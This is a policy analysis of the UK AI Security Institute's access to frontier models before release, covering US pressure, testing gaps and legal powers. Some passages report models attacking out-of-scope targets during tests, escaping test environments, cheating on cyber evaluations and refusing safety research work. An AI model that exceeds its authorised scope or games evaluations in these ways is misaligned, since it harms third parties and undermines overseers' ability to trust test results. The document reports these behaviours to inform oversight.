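Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute in 2025 over whether the company had kept its Seoul commitments. The critics did not allege that a government had interfered. That December, Google DeepMind promised AISI priority access to its frontier models, though this may not have been a response to the criticism.

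In these cases, developers left gaps in outside testing that no government was known to want, so a missing test in 2026 is not in itself a sign of political pressure.

### Before and after September 2026

The date of the White House request is unknown, but 1 September is a reasonable dividing line because Mythos 5.1 is the earliest model the request could plausibly have affected. Eleven launches in the table came before then. AISI tested six of them before release, if Opus 5 is included. The timing is unclear for three, and nothing is public about the other two. Of the five launches since then, AISI tested one before release and did not test another before release. Two are unconfirmed, and the timing of the fifth is unclear.

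Among launches with a known outcome, AISI's record of testing models before release fell from six out of six to one out of two. The fall depends on a single model and is weak evidence of influence from Washington. If AISI had been certain to miss one of these eight launches for unrelated reasons, the chance of that miss falling among the last two would have been two in eight, or 25 per cent.

If ITPro was right about the launches of 22 September, AISI would have missed three of the last four launches with a known outcome, after missing none of the previous six. If the three misses fell at random, the chance of all of them being among the last four is about 3 per cent, so this would be fairly good evidence that something had changed. But this calculation treats the misses as independent, and the two on 22 September might not be. One decision could have caused both, or ITPro could have misread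 one Politico story and been wrong about both.

The earlier record may also be worse than six out of six. If AISI did not have Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch, it missed one of seven known cases before September. If two misses were then spread at random over the nine known cases, the chance that at least one would fall among the last two launches would be about 42 per cent. And if AISI missed all five of the earlier launches whose status is unclear or undisclosed, its rate before September was six out of eleven, close to the one out of two for the last two launches.

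The earlier rate is probably too high, because companies and institutes choose what to disclose. AISI has a reason to announce a successful test but rarely has one to announce that it did not receive a model. The omission of Mythos 5.1 became public because British officials talked to the press. Similar omissions in 2025, when fewer journalists were watching, could easily have gone unnoticed.

Even a real fall in the rate would not establish its cause, because the September launches differed from earlier ones in other ways. A company might share restricted models such as Mythos 5.1 with fewer outsiders, but restriction alone does not explain the omission, because AISI received Mythos 5 as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also limited to a small set of partners. Anthropic also restricted Mythos 5.1 by country, which was new in September.

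Anthropic was still using outside testers. In its system card for the September models, it reports that a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. The passage does not name the partner.

AISI also had a partial substitute in Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, the two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.1 has extra filters. AISI could have bought access to Fable 5.1 and learned a fair amount about how it behaves, though less about the cyber-attack and biology skills that the filters block.

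The launches of 22 September may have been too minor to attract much outside testing. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol as a cheaper alternative to Astra and found no clear improvement in cyber capabilities over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It skipped its most demanding biological tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on the easier ones. OpenAI names no outside tester in the system card's section on Sol and Luna, whereas for Astra it names AISI, Apollo and several private firms. For these two models, a lighter testing programme is a better explanation than political pressure, because a White House objection to AISI would not explain why the private firms are missing too.

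That argument is less convincing for Claude Opus 5.5, because AISI apparently tested Opus 5 before release even though Anthropic said in July that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. AISI therefore seems to test some models that fall short of the industry-wide jumps its director described, so the lack of a major advance would be a weak reason to assume that nobody offered Opus 5.5 to AISI.

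Short schedules could cause tests to be missed even if nobody objected to a particular test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June. Including those in the table, there were six launches between 28 May and 22 September, or one about every 23 days. Four of the five gaps between them were shorter than the 30 days that the June executive order allows American testers. Not every model would qualify for the process, but if American testers used their full 30 days on those that did, they would often still be testing one model when Anthropic was ready to launch the next, and AISI would be further behind.

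More launches after the October reversal would help to separate these explanations. If the request kept models from AISI, tests before release should have resumed soon after the reversal, whereas if short schedules or minor updates were the cause, the gaps should have continued. AISI published four posts between 12 and 26 October but did not announce a test of a newly launched commercial model in any of them. The public therefore does not know, for any launch since the reversal, whether AISI tested the model first.

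Even for Astra, researchers cannot currently tell whether AISI received the model later than CAISI did. A useful comparison would need more cases with better records. Ideally, each developer would publish each model's launch date, the date each institute received it and the version each received. With data on 20 or 30 launches, researchers could compare models of similar importance and check whether AISI got them later than CAISI.

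### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer decide who tests it. AISI can download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and publish the results, even if the developer or the White House objects. In July 2026 it did this with two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and assessed a third, Kimi K3, jointly with CAISI. It can test American open-weight models the same way, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, which Hindustan Times reported as an open-weight release in August.

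Researchers who have a model's weights can also run tests that are difficult through a company's own service. In October AISI examined whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes open-weight protein models safer. It found that the method worked, but that fine-tuning, or training the model further on new data, might undo its effect. To test this, researchers need a copy they can retrain, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

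Open models can partly replace the closed ones that AISI does not receive. In its July comparison, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, AISI could expect to study an open model with roughly the cyber skills of Mythos 5.1 between January and April 2027, without needing permission. It would learn the general level of danger, but not the particular weaknesses of Anthropic's model or its safeguards.

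Tests of an open-weight model usually start after release, when it is too late to prevent harm. Thousands of people may already have copies, and the developer cannot take them back.

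## What testing by a second country adds

AISI's published results give some idea of what developers and the public lose when the institute doesn't get a model before release. Its early tests of GPT-6 Astra found behaviour that OpenAI's own tests had not, which is the best public evidence for having a second tester. There is less evidence that the second tester should belong to another government, and the case for that depends mostly on what the other government does with the results.

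### What AISI found in American models

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

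Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview to selected partners, so most outsiders could not check what the company said about it. AISI, which was not selling the model, gave them a separate measurement.

About a month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from 3 to 6 could be chance, since two equally capable models with success rates in this range would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reports that no model had solved it before. An institute that receives only one version of a model can miss changes like this.

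AISI's study of GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September, examined what the model would do without permission. AISI gave OpenAI models a security task in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked targets outside it. Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

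OpenAI had tested for something similar and got the opposite ranking. It gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted a shortcut in the surrounding test equipment. In its system card, OpenAI reports that at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of cases and Astra never did. It describes Astra as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". Both results can be correct, because a model may have learned to avoid one kind of forbidden target but not others. OpenAI warns that its test covered only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

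Someone who saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra was safer than Sol in this respect. AISI's test makes that much less certain, though the 29.2 per cent figure needs careful interpretation. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It may also have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently from how it would on the real internet.

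AISI's findings were available on launch day to people who read the long system card. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* found them there, while Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI for leaving them out of its launch announcement. The early test informed the launch, but OpenAI still released the model, relying on its filters and monitoring.

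Other results have been more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, including by the early version of Claude Opus 4.5, although some models often refused to do the research.

It is harder to show that AISI's work has led a developer to repair a particular safeguard before a particular launch. Narayan said in December 2025 that AISI worked with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which quotes him, also reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an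 improvement of roughly 40 times. Some of that improvement may be due to AISI, but the developers were also working on their safeguards and had other testers.

GPT-6 Astra is a more specific example. OpenAI says that internal and external testers attacked the model's safeguards, that it made repairs afterwards, and that it checked Astra against methods that had worked in earlier rounds. Pre-release testing is meant to work this way. However, OpenAI's summary does not separate AISI's contribution from those of its own staff and private firms, so it is unclear how much difference AISI's absence would have made.

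### Models that both institutes tested

The best way to find out what a British test adds to an American one would be to compare their results on the same unreleased model. CAISI has published too little about recent American models to allow this. The two institutes tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly in 2024, so those tests were not independent checks on each other. Their July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 was also joint. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

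CAISI and AISI did test another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, separately. CAISI judged it about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks alone.

The institutes differed more about the trend. CAISI reported that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, while AISI found that the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. Both could be right, because CAISI covered five fields, including mathematics and software development, and AISI covered one. But CAISI listed cybersecurity among the areas where DeepSeek's model was closer to GPT-5 than its developer claimed, so the difference in coverage may not fully explain the disagreement.

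A defender would plan differently depending on which estimate they believed. An open model with Astra's cyber skills would arrive around May 2027 if open models are eight months behind, or around January 2027 if they are four months behind. The Decoder suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and an American agency charged with assessing international competition does have some interest in finding that America is ahead, though nobody has shown that this affected the result. A separate British measurement is useful partly because readers can check CAISI's result against it.

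### The case for US review first

The official who defended the White House request said the reason for it was the security of American systems. Spelled out, the argument is that a new model can find weaknesses in those systems, fixing them takes time, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so allies should wait until the Americans have finished.

**There is good evidence that the model can find weaknesses in American systems.** OpenAI reported that Astra broke out of a web browser's protections to take control of the computer running it, and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private tester Irregular, reports that the model also found previously unknown flaws in server software and in a common browser, although Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections. Government departments and companies in both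 America and Britain presumably use software like this, and a flaw in a common browser is equally a problem for both countries.

**Repairs take time.** On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, OpenAI was still telling the maintainers of the affected software about two of the flaws, according to Fortune (2026). The maintainers then have to write a repair, and every user has to install it. But this argument supports a much longer delay than a two-week review. If the purpose is to secure American systems before anyone else has the model, the developer should postpone the public launch too. Delaying only AISI's access protects American systems from British testers for a few days, but the launch then exposes those systems to everyone who can get round the model's safeguards.

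**Every extra recipient adds risk.** AISI's own record lends this some support. In late July, agents attacked real targets during tests in which AISI had connected the models to the live internet and switched off their cyber filters. OpenAI counted 19 such events, two involving its own GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. In its account of the incident, AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". It later tightened its test environment, and on 1 October it described the changes and the work that remained. An American official could reasonably have worried in September about giving AISI a more capable model.

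However, this was a failure of containment, not a leak of the model or its findings. A second testing organisation reported similar incidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic had both lost control of agents in their own evaluations. Better rules on how everyone runs these tests would address this risk more directly than a rule about nationality. AISI ran its newest cyber test without internet access.

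The stronger worry about leaks concerns what testers learn. A foreign government with early access could discover a flaw in American systems and keep it for its own spies. This is less alarming with Britain, a close intelligence ally, than with most countries, but an official might still prefer that no foreign government had the chance. AISI could be required to report every serious flaw to the developer and the US government immediately. It could also test the model on the developer's computers, so that it never held a copy.

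Giving AISI a model adds less to the risk of a leak when many others already have it, as with Mythos 5.1. One more careful recipient probably adds little to that risk if 30 companies can already use the model, but it is a large increase if only the developer and CAISI have it.

The argument therefore supports giving American testers early access to a model, and perhaps the first few days alone with it. It does not establish that AISI should wait until they finish, which would be justified only if the extra risk from British testing outweighed the value of what British testers might find. The official did not address that value in the remarks Politico reported.

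### What allies and developers lose

Britain's systems are exposed to a new model on the same day as America's. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He did not say which models the attackers used, so it is unclear whether earlier testing would have prevented any of these attacks. Allies may be exposed even before a model is released. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

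AISI's latest result shows what an ally can do with its own tests. On 1 December it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger security than the one it used in April. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A set-up error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network.

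Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the design, published advice alongside the results. It told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix flaws within hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy technology chief, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

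It is less clear how much the timing of AISI's access mattered here. The results came out about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release and nearly three months after GPT-6 Astra's. Haigh also acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that his advice wasn't new. Companies could have followed most of it without any test. Early access would matter more if AISI passed urgent findings to the NCSC before launch, which it could do without the public knowing.

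OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is the first public sign that AISI received early access to a model launched since the October reversal.

Without a second institute's tests, developers lose a chance to find mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute catches 60 per cent of a model's serious problems. One institute alone would miss 40 per cent, while two working independently would together miss only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If both ran the same tests in the same way, the second would find nothing new and they would still miss 40 per cent. AISI and CAISI fall between these two cases, since they have shared methods and staff but also run separate research programmes. AISI's Astra study drew on earlier incidents in which agents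 had acted outside their tests, so AISI's own failure in July may have helped it decide what to test for.

A private American firm could also provide a second opinion without raising questions about foreign governments. Apollo and Irregular both tested Astra, but neither can warn a country's hospitals and ministries with a government's authority. A foreign institute is also harder for the White House to silence. The administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reports on leading models, whereas AISI published its unflattering Astra study four days after Politico revealed the request to withhold models from it. AISI did so even though it depends on developers' goodwill, which gives it a reason to be cautious.

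### Seven days instead of 21

When the launch date is fixed, a delay in access can become an exclusion. Suppose a developer has a model ready 21 days before launch and American testers have exclusive access for the first 14. AISI then has seven days to test it before launch. These figures are hypothetical, and the length of the real American reviews isn't public.

Computing time would not be the main problem. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve runs of that length would take about 21 days one after another, which is the developer's whole window. They would take two or three days if run side by side, and cost around $5,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, so a batch of its runs could finish in about a day.

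People's time is much scarcer. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so someone has to read what the model did before trusting a score. Someone also has to notice errors like the one in Zero Energy. If AISI spends one day setting up, three on the runs, two checking them and one writing to the developer, it has used all seven days. The developer would then receive the findings on launch day, with no time to fix anything.

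AISI could choose a narrower test. If its experts can still get round a model's safeguards in several hours, as they could in 2025, a week is enough to find a weakness and describe it. The company might then block that method before launch, but AISI would have little time to check whether a slightly different method still worked. It would probably have to give up designing new tests for unexpected behaviour, where a second tester is most likely to find something the first missed.

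The table shows how much the result depends on the order of testing. All figures are assumptions, and in each row the model is ready 21 days before its planned launch.

| Arrangement | AISI's days before launch | What AISI could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Both institutes test at once | 21 | Run standard tests, investigate surprises and check repairs |
| 14-day US review first | 7 | Run standard tests and report, with almost no time for repairs |
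| 14-day US review first; launch moves forward four days | 3 | Run one batch of tests and hardly check it |
| 30-day US review first | 0 | Start nine days after launch |

If AISI needs the full 21 days and begins on day 15, it finishes two weeks after launch. That delay may be acceptable for a model with strong safeguards and modest new abilities, but if the model can break into well-protected networks, criminals would have two weeks to look for weaknesses that AISI might have reported. If the developer never puts the model on general sale, AISI can't finish the work later without the developer's agreement.

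Postponing the launch by two weeks would restore AISI's testing time, but it would burden the developer, and competitors might release first. It would be less of a burden if both institutes tested the model at the same time, as they did in 2024. CAISI could still receive the model a few days earlier to look for urgent flaws in American systems. If CAISI started three days early, AISI would have 18 days, enough for most of what it could do in 21.

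## Who can demand answers or access

AISI had no legal right to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and neither Anthropic nor the White House had a clear legal duty to explain why the institute did not receive it. British MPs could question the company and their own ministers, but only Congress and the American courts can compel answers from the officials in Washington who made the request. The European Commission could perhaps have demanded access to the underlying model, but only for its own purposes.

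### Questions from Parliament

Two Commons committees were asking about AI safety rules before the White House request became public. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether the government still thought developers' voluntary commitments were sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She was responding to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mythos 5.1 had been out for three days, but the press had not yet reported that AISI lacked it.

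Liam Byrne's committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked more directly about access. On 22 September it sent ten questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). They covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the committee wanted written answers before a hearing on 13 October. A full answer on access would have listed the September models that AISI had received. It would not have had to explain why any were missing, because the committee wrote two days before Politico revealed the request and couldn't ask about it.

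Ministers volunteered little information. On 23 September Narayan (2026) replied to a letter from Byrne about regulation. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and enclosed an article he had written for the Times. He did not mention access to American models, although by his later account he was probably already discussing it with the US government.

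The Telegraph had reported the American reversal before the hearing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then the four companies, then AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said safety rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI agreed that some should be, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would not endorse a mandatory framework, and Rob Sherman of Meta pointed to Britain's existing sector regulators.

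According to Infobae, De Zoete told MPs that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which now oversees AISI, also confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for the time being.

Booth-Smith and Duff Gordon promised that if AISI or the intelligence agencies brought convincing evidence that a model was dangerous, Anthropic would withdraw it and OpenAI could stop its training or deployment, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Both men added that they can't always switch off a model that another company hosts. The promise means less if the developer also decides whether AISI gets the model, since AISI could hardly have produced such evidence about Mythos 5.1 without testing it.

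The committee could have pressed harder, because Commons select committees have the power to send for "persons, papers and records". In November 2018 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee used this power on Ted Kramer, the founder of an app company that was suing Facebook. Kramer was in London on business with internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The committee ordered him to hand them over and published about 250 pages the following month.

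Anthropic and OpenAI both have staff in London, so Byrne's committee could order them to produce the companies' correspondence with ONCD. The companies might reply that the documents were in San Francisco, and the Commons, which last fined anyone in 1666, has no practical way to punish a company for withholding them. It also can't summon Booth-Smith, because it has no power to summon members of the House of Lords.

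### What the committee recommended

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The MPs found that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release" or ensure that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

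The duty to reassess would have been the most useful of these in September. Mythos 5.1 was a new version of a model that AISI had tested before. If its capabilities had changed materially, Anthropic would have needed a new evaluation. But the evaluator would only have had to be independent, so Anthropic might have chosen an American firm. The power to prohibit deployment would have achieved nothing, because Anthropic was already keeping the model out of Britain.

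The committee notes that companies in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", develop most of the leading models.

Governments normally respond to a select committee report within two months, so this response should come by mid-January 2027. Past responses give MPs little reason to expect quick legislation. In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

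Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In January 2025 its ministers agreed that Britain needed AI legislation and said they would put AISI on a statutory footing. They aimed to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The law might therefore not have given AISI a right of access to any model.

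By July 2025 the emphasis had changed. When an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. Under that approach, a medical regulator might check a diagnostic tool, but nobody has to examine the general-purpose model behind it before release. Narayan gave a similar answer in April 2026 when asked about compulsory independent assessments, according to Parallel Parliament. The government had still not introduced a bill by December 2025, when an opinion piece, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), reminded ministers of the manifesto.

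The 2024 recommendation to name developers that refuse access would have been easy to adopt, and would have helped in September. If the government had published a list of the models AISI received, the public would have known that Mythos 5.1 was missing without a leak to the Financial Times. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had matched the early access that Google DeepMind gave AISI to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament.

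Byrne's committee wants a law, and on 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for AI legislation, along with an oversight body "with teeth" that would regulate the whole supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

### Questions in Washington and New York

Congress could find out more than Parliament because its committees can subpoena documents and testimony from both the officials who made the request and the companies that received it. Congress created ONCD by statute and the Senate confirms its director, so the White House would have a weaker case for keeping Sean Cairncross from testifying than it would for a personal adviser to the president. The administration might claim executive privilege over advice to Trump, but that claim would be harder to make for a message that ONCD sent to a private company.

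However, Congress doesn't appear to have used these powers on behalf of AISI. Its members have asked about the June export order and CAISI's missing reports, but no public letter or hearing on the British institute's access has come to light. Members of the minority party can write letters but generally can't issue subpoenas, and American politicians have little to gain from defending a foreign institute's access.

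On 5 October, while the request was apparently still in force, Julie Menin, the speaker of New York City's council, questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google under oath. According to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026), she asked them to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that the company does not release models it considers unsafe, and cited its collaboration with the American and British governments. The council may not have realised that it could also have asked OpenAI which models the British had received since 1 September, and so put the company's answer on the record under oath.

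### What disclosure laws would have revealed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most directly applicable disclosure law because it covers both Anthropic and OpenAI. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report that states, among other things, how much third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. Deployment means making the model available for others to use, so a limited release like that of Mythos 5.1 probably counts, but giving a model to an institute mainly for evaluation does not.

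A developer could meet this duty by stating that several outside organisations had tested the model. It does not have to name AISI, list evaluators it turned away or mention a government's request, and it may redact details to protect national security. A disclosure under SB 53 would therefore have shown whether outsiders assessed Mythos 5.1, but not why AISI was not among them.

Another part of SB 53 could be more useful to AISI. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic wrote into its framework that AISI would test every major model before release, skipping the test could break Californian law. The company would then have a legal reason to refuse an informal request from Washington. But it could remove the promise later, as long as it published the change and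 its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It does not cover the events of September, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and a request to delay a test is not a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits of developers, which might reveal who tested a model and when. However, a later audit could not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

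These laws apply to companies, so they would not require the White House to disclose anything. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that prominent organisations from the left and right had asked the administration to release its unpublished framework for testing frontier models. Publishing the framework would confirm the senior official's claim that it was established policy for American testers to go first if it contains that rule, and would make the claim look much weaker if it doesn't.

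Anyone can also request official records. Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, public bodies normally have 20 working days to reply, so a request that reached the Cabinet Office on 9 September would have been due an answer by 7 October. But officials may withhold information that would harm national security, commercial interests or relations with another country, and they can take longer when they must weigh the public interest. Material that a company supplied in confidence has stronger protection.

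The requester would have had the best chance with a narrow question, such as the dates on which AISI asked for Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic replied. A government that refuses to discuss which models it tests might well refuse to answer that too, and an appeal to the Information Commissioner can take months. The American freedom of information law covers federal agencies such as the Commerce Department, but not White House staff whose only function is to advise the president, so a request to ONCD could start with a dispute over whether the law applies to it.

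### Protection for employees

A company employee who saw a message from ONCD in September would have had little legal protection for making it public. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper or a foreign parliament. A two-week delay to a British test would also be hard to describe as a specific danger.

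British law is broader in some ways. It protects workers who disclose a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health and safety, if they follow the right procedure. A London employee of Anthropic could argue that releasing a model without AISI's test endangered people, but could not easily argue that the release broke a legal obligation, because AISI's access was voluntary. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of its AI Act, but releasing a model without the British test does not breach the Act.

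Former employees told Byrne's committee about contracts and financial disincentives that discourage people from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law. MPs responded by recommending protected channels for whistleblowers. Parliamentary privilege already prevents British courts from holding witnesses liable for what they tell a committee, but it doesn't protect their shares or job offers in California. To help in a case like the September request, a law would have to protect disclosures about government pressure on safety testing even when nobody had broken a rule. Until such a law exists, anonymity is probably the better protection, and Politico gave it to the person "familiar with the matter" who spoke to it.

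### Powers to demand a model

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any public body over the developers of general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, it can require documents and information (Article 91). If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). For that evaluation, it can demand access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also make the developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market (Article 93).

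Under Article 101, a developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a month before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic could have argued that the Act didn't apply to Mythos 5.1, because the Act covers models that a company places on the EU market and only American organisations could use this one. The Commission's best reply would have been to point to Fable 5.1, the filtered public version of the same model. If Anthropic offered Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Commission could have asked to evaluate the model beneath the filters. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

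Article 92 would still have been a slow way to get a test before launch. The Commission must consult a board of member states before an evaluation, give its reasons and set a deadline for access. These powers suit investigations that last months. Any results would have belonged to the Commission under confidentiality rules, and Britain is no longer an EU member.

The Commission might have done better by asking for an explanation, because the EU's code of practice requires Anthropic to explain to it how it used independent evaluators, or why it used none. The Commission could then have formally requested records, and supplying misleading information can lead to a fine. Anthropic might have argued that its conversations with the White House had nothing to do with compliance.

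A British access law would need to cover models that haven't been launched in Britain. If the duty applied only to products on the British market, a developer could avoid it by releasing a model in America first, as Anthropic did in September. Parliament could apply the duty to any frontier developer that does business in Britain, which would include Anthropic through its London office and its other products.

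Enforcing such a duty abroad is harder. In October 2025 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer information requests under the Online Safety Act. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and it refused to pay. Anthropic would probably take a demand more seriously, because it has customers and staff in Britain and a good relationship with the government there to protect.

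Some proposals would give the US government similar powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants the government to examine each covered developer "from the outset", by testing its models and inspecting its safety practices. The government could also intervene in an emergency, subject to prompt court review. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory vetting through CAISI or private verification organisations. It argues that, in practice, the government already has a standing veto over releases.

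Laws like these could make American reviews more open, because officials would have to act under published rules. They could also make AISI's position worse. If Congress gave CAISI a legal right to test each model first, AISI would have to wait even if the White House didn't ask companies to delay its access.

### When American law forbids what another country requires

If a British law required Anthropic to give AISI each new model 21 days before launch, an American order like the one of June 2026 could still forbid giving the model to foreigners without a licence. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but if the Commerce Department refused, the company could not obey both governments. Breaking American export law can lead to a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic would almost certainly obey the American order, and might cancel the British launch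 to limit the damage. British customers would then lose the product, and AISI still wouldn't have the model.

Britain and the United States have had a similar dispute before. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American export restrictions to foreign companies using American technology to make equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. In August the British trade secretary used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to order four companies in Britain not to comply. The engineering firm John Brown shipped its turbines from Scotland, and the US penalized it. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November after negotiations with his allies.

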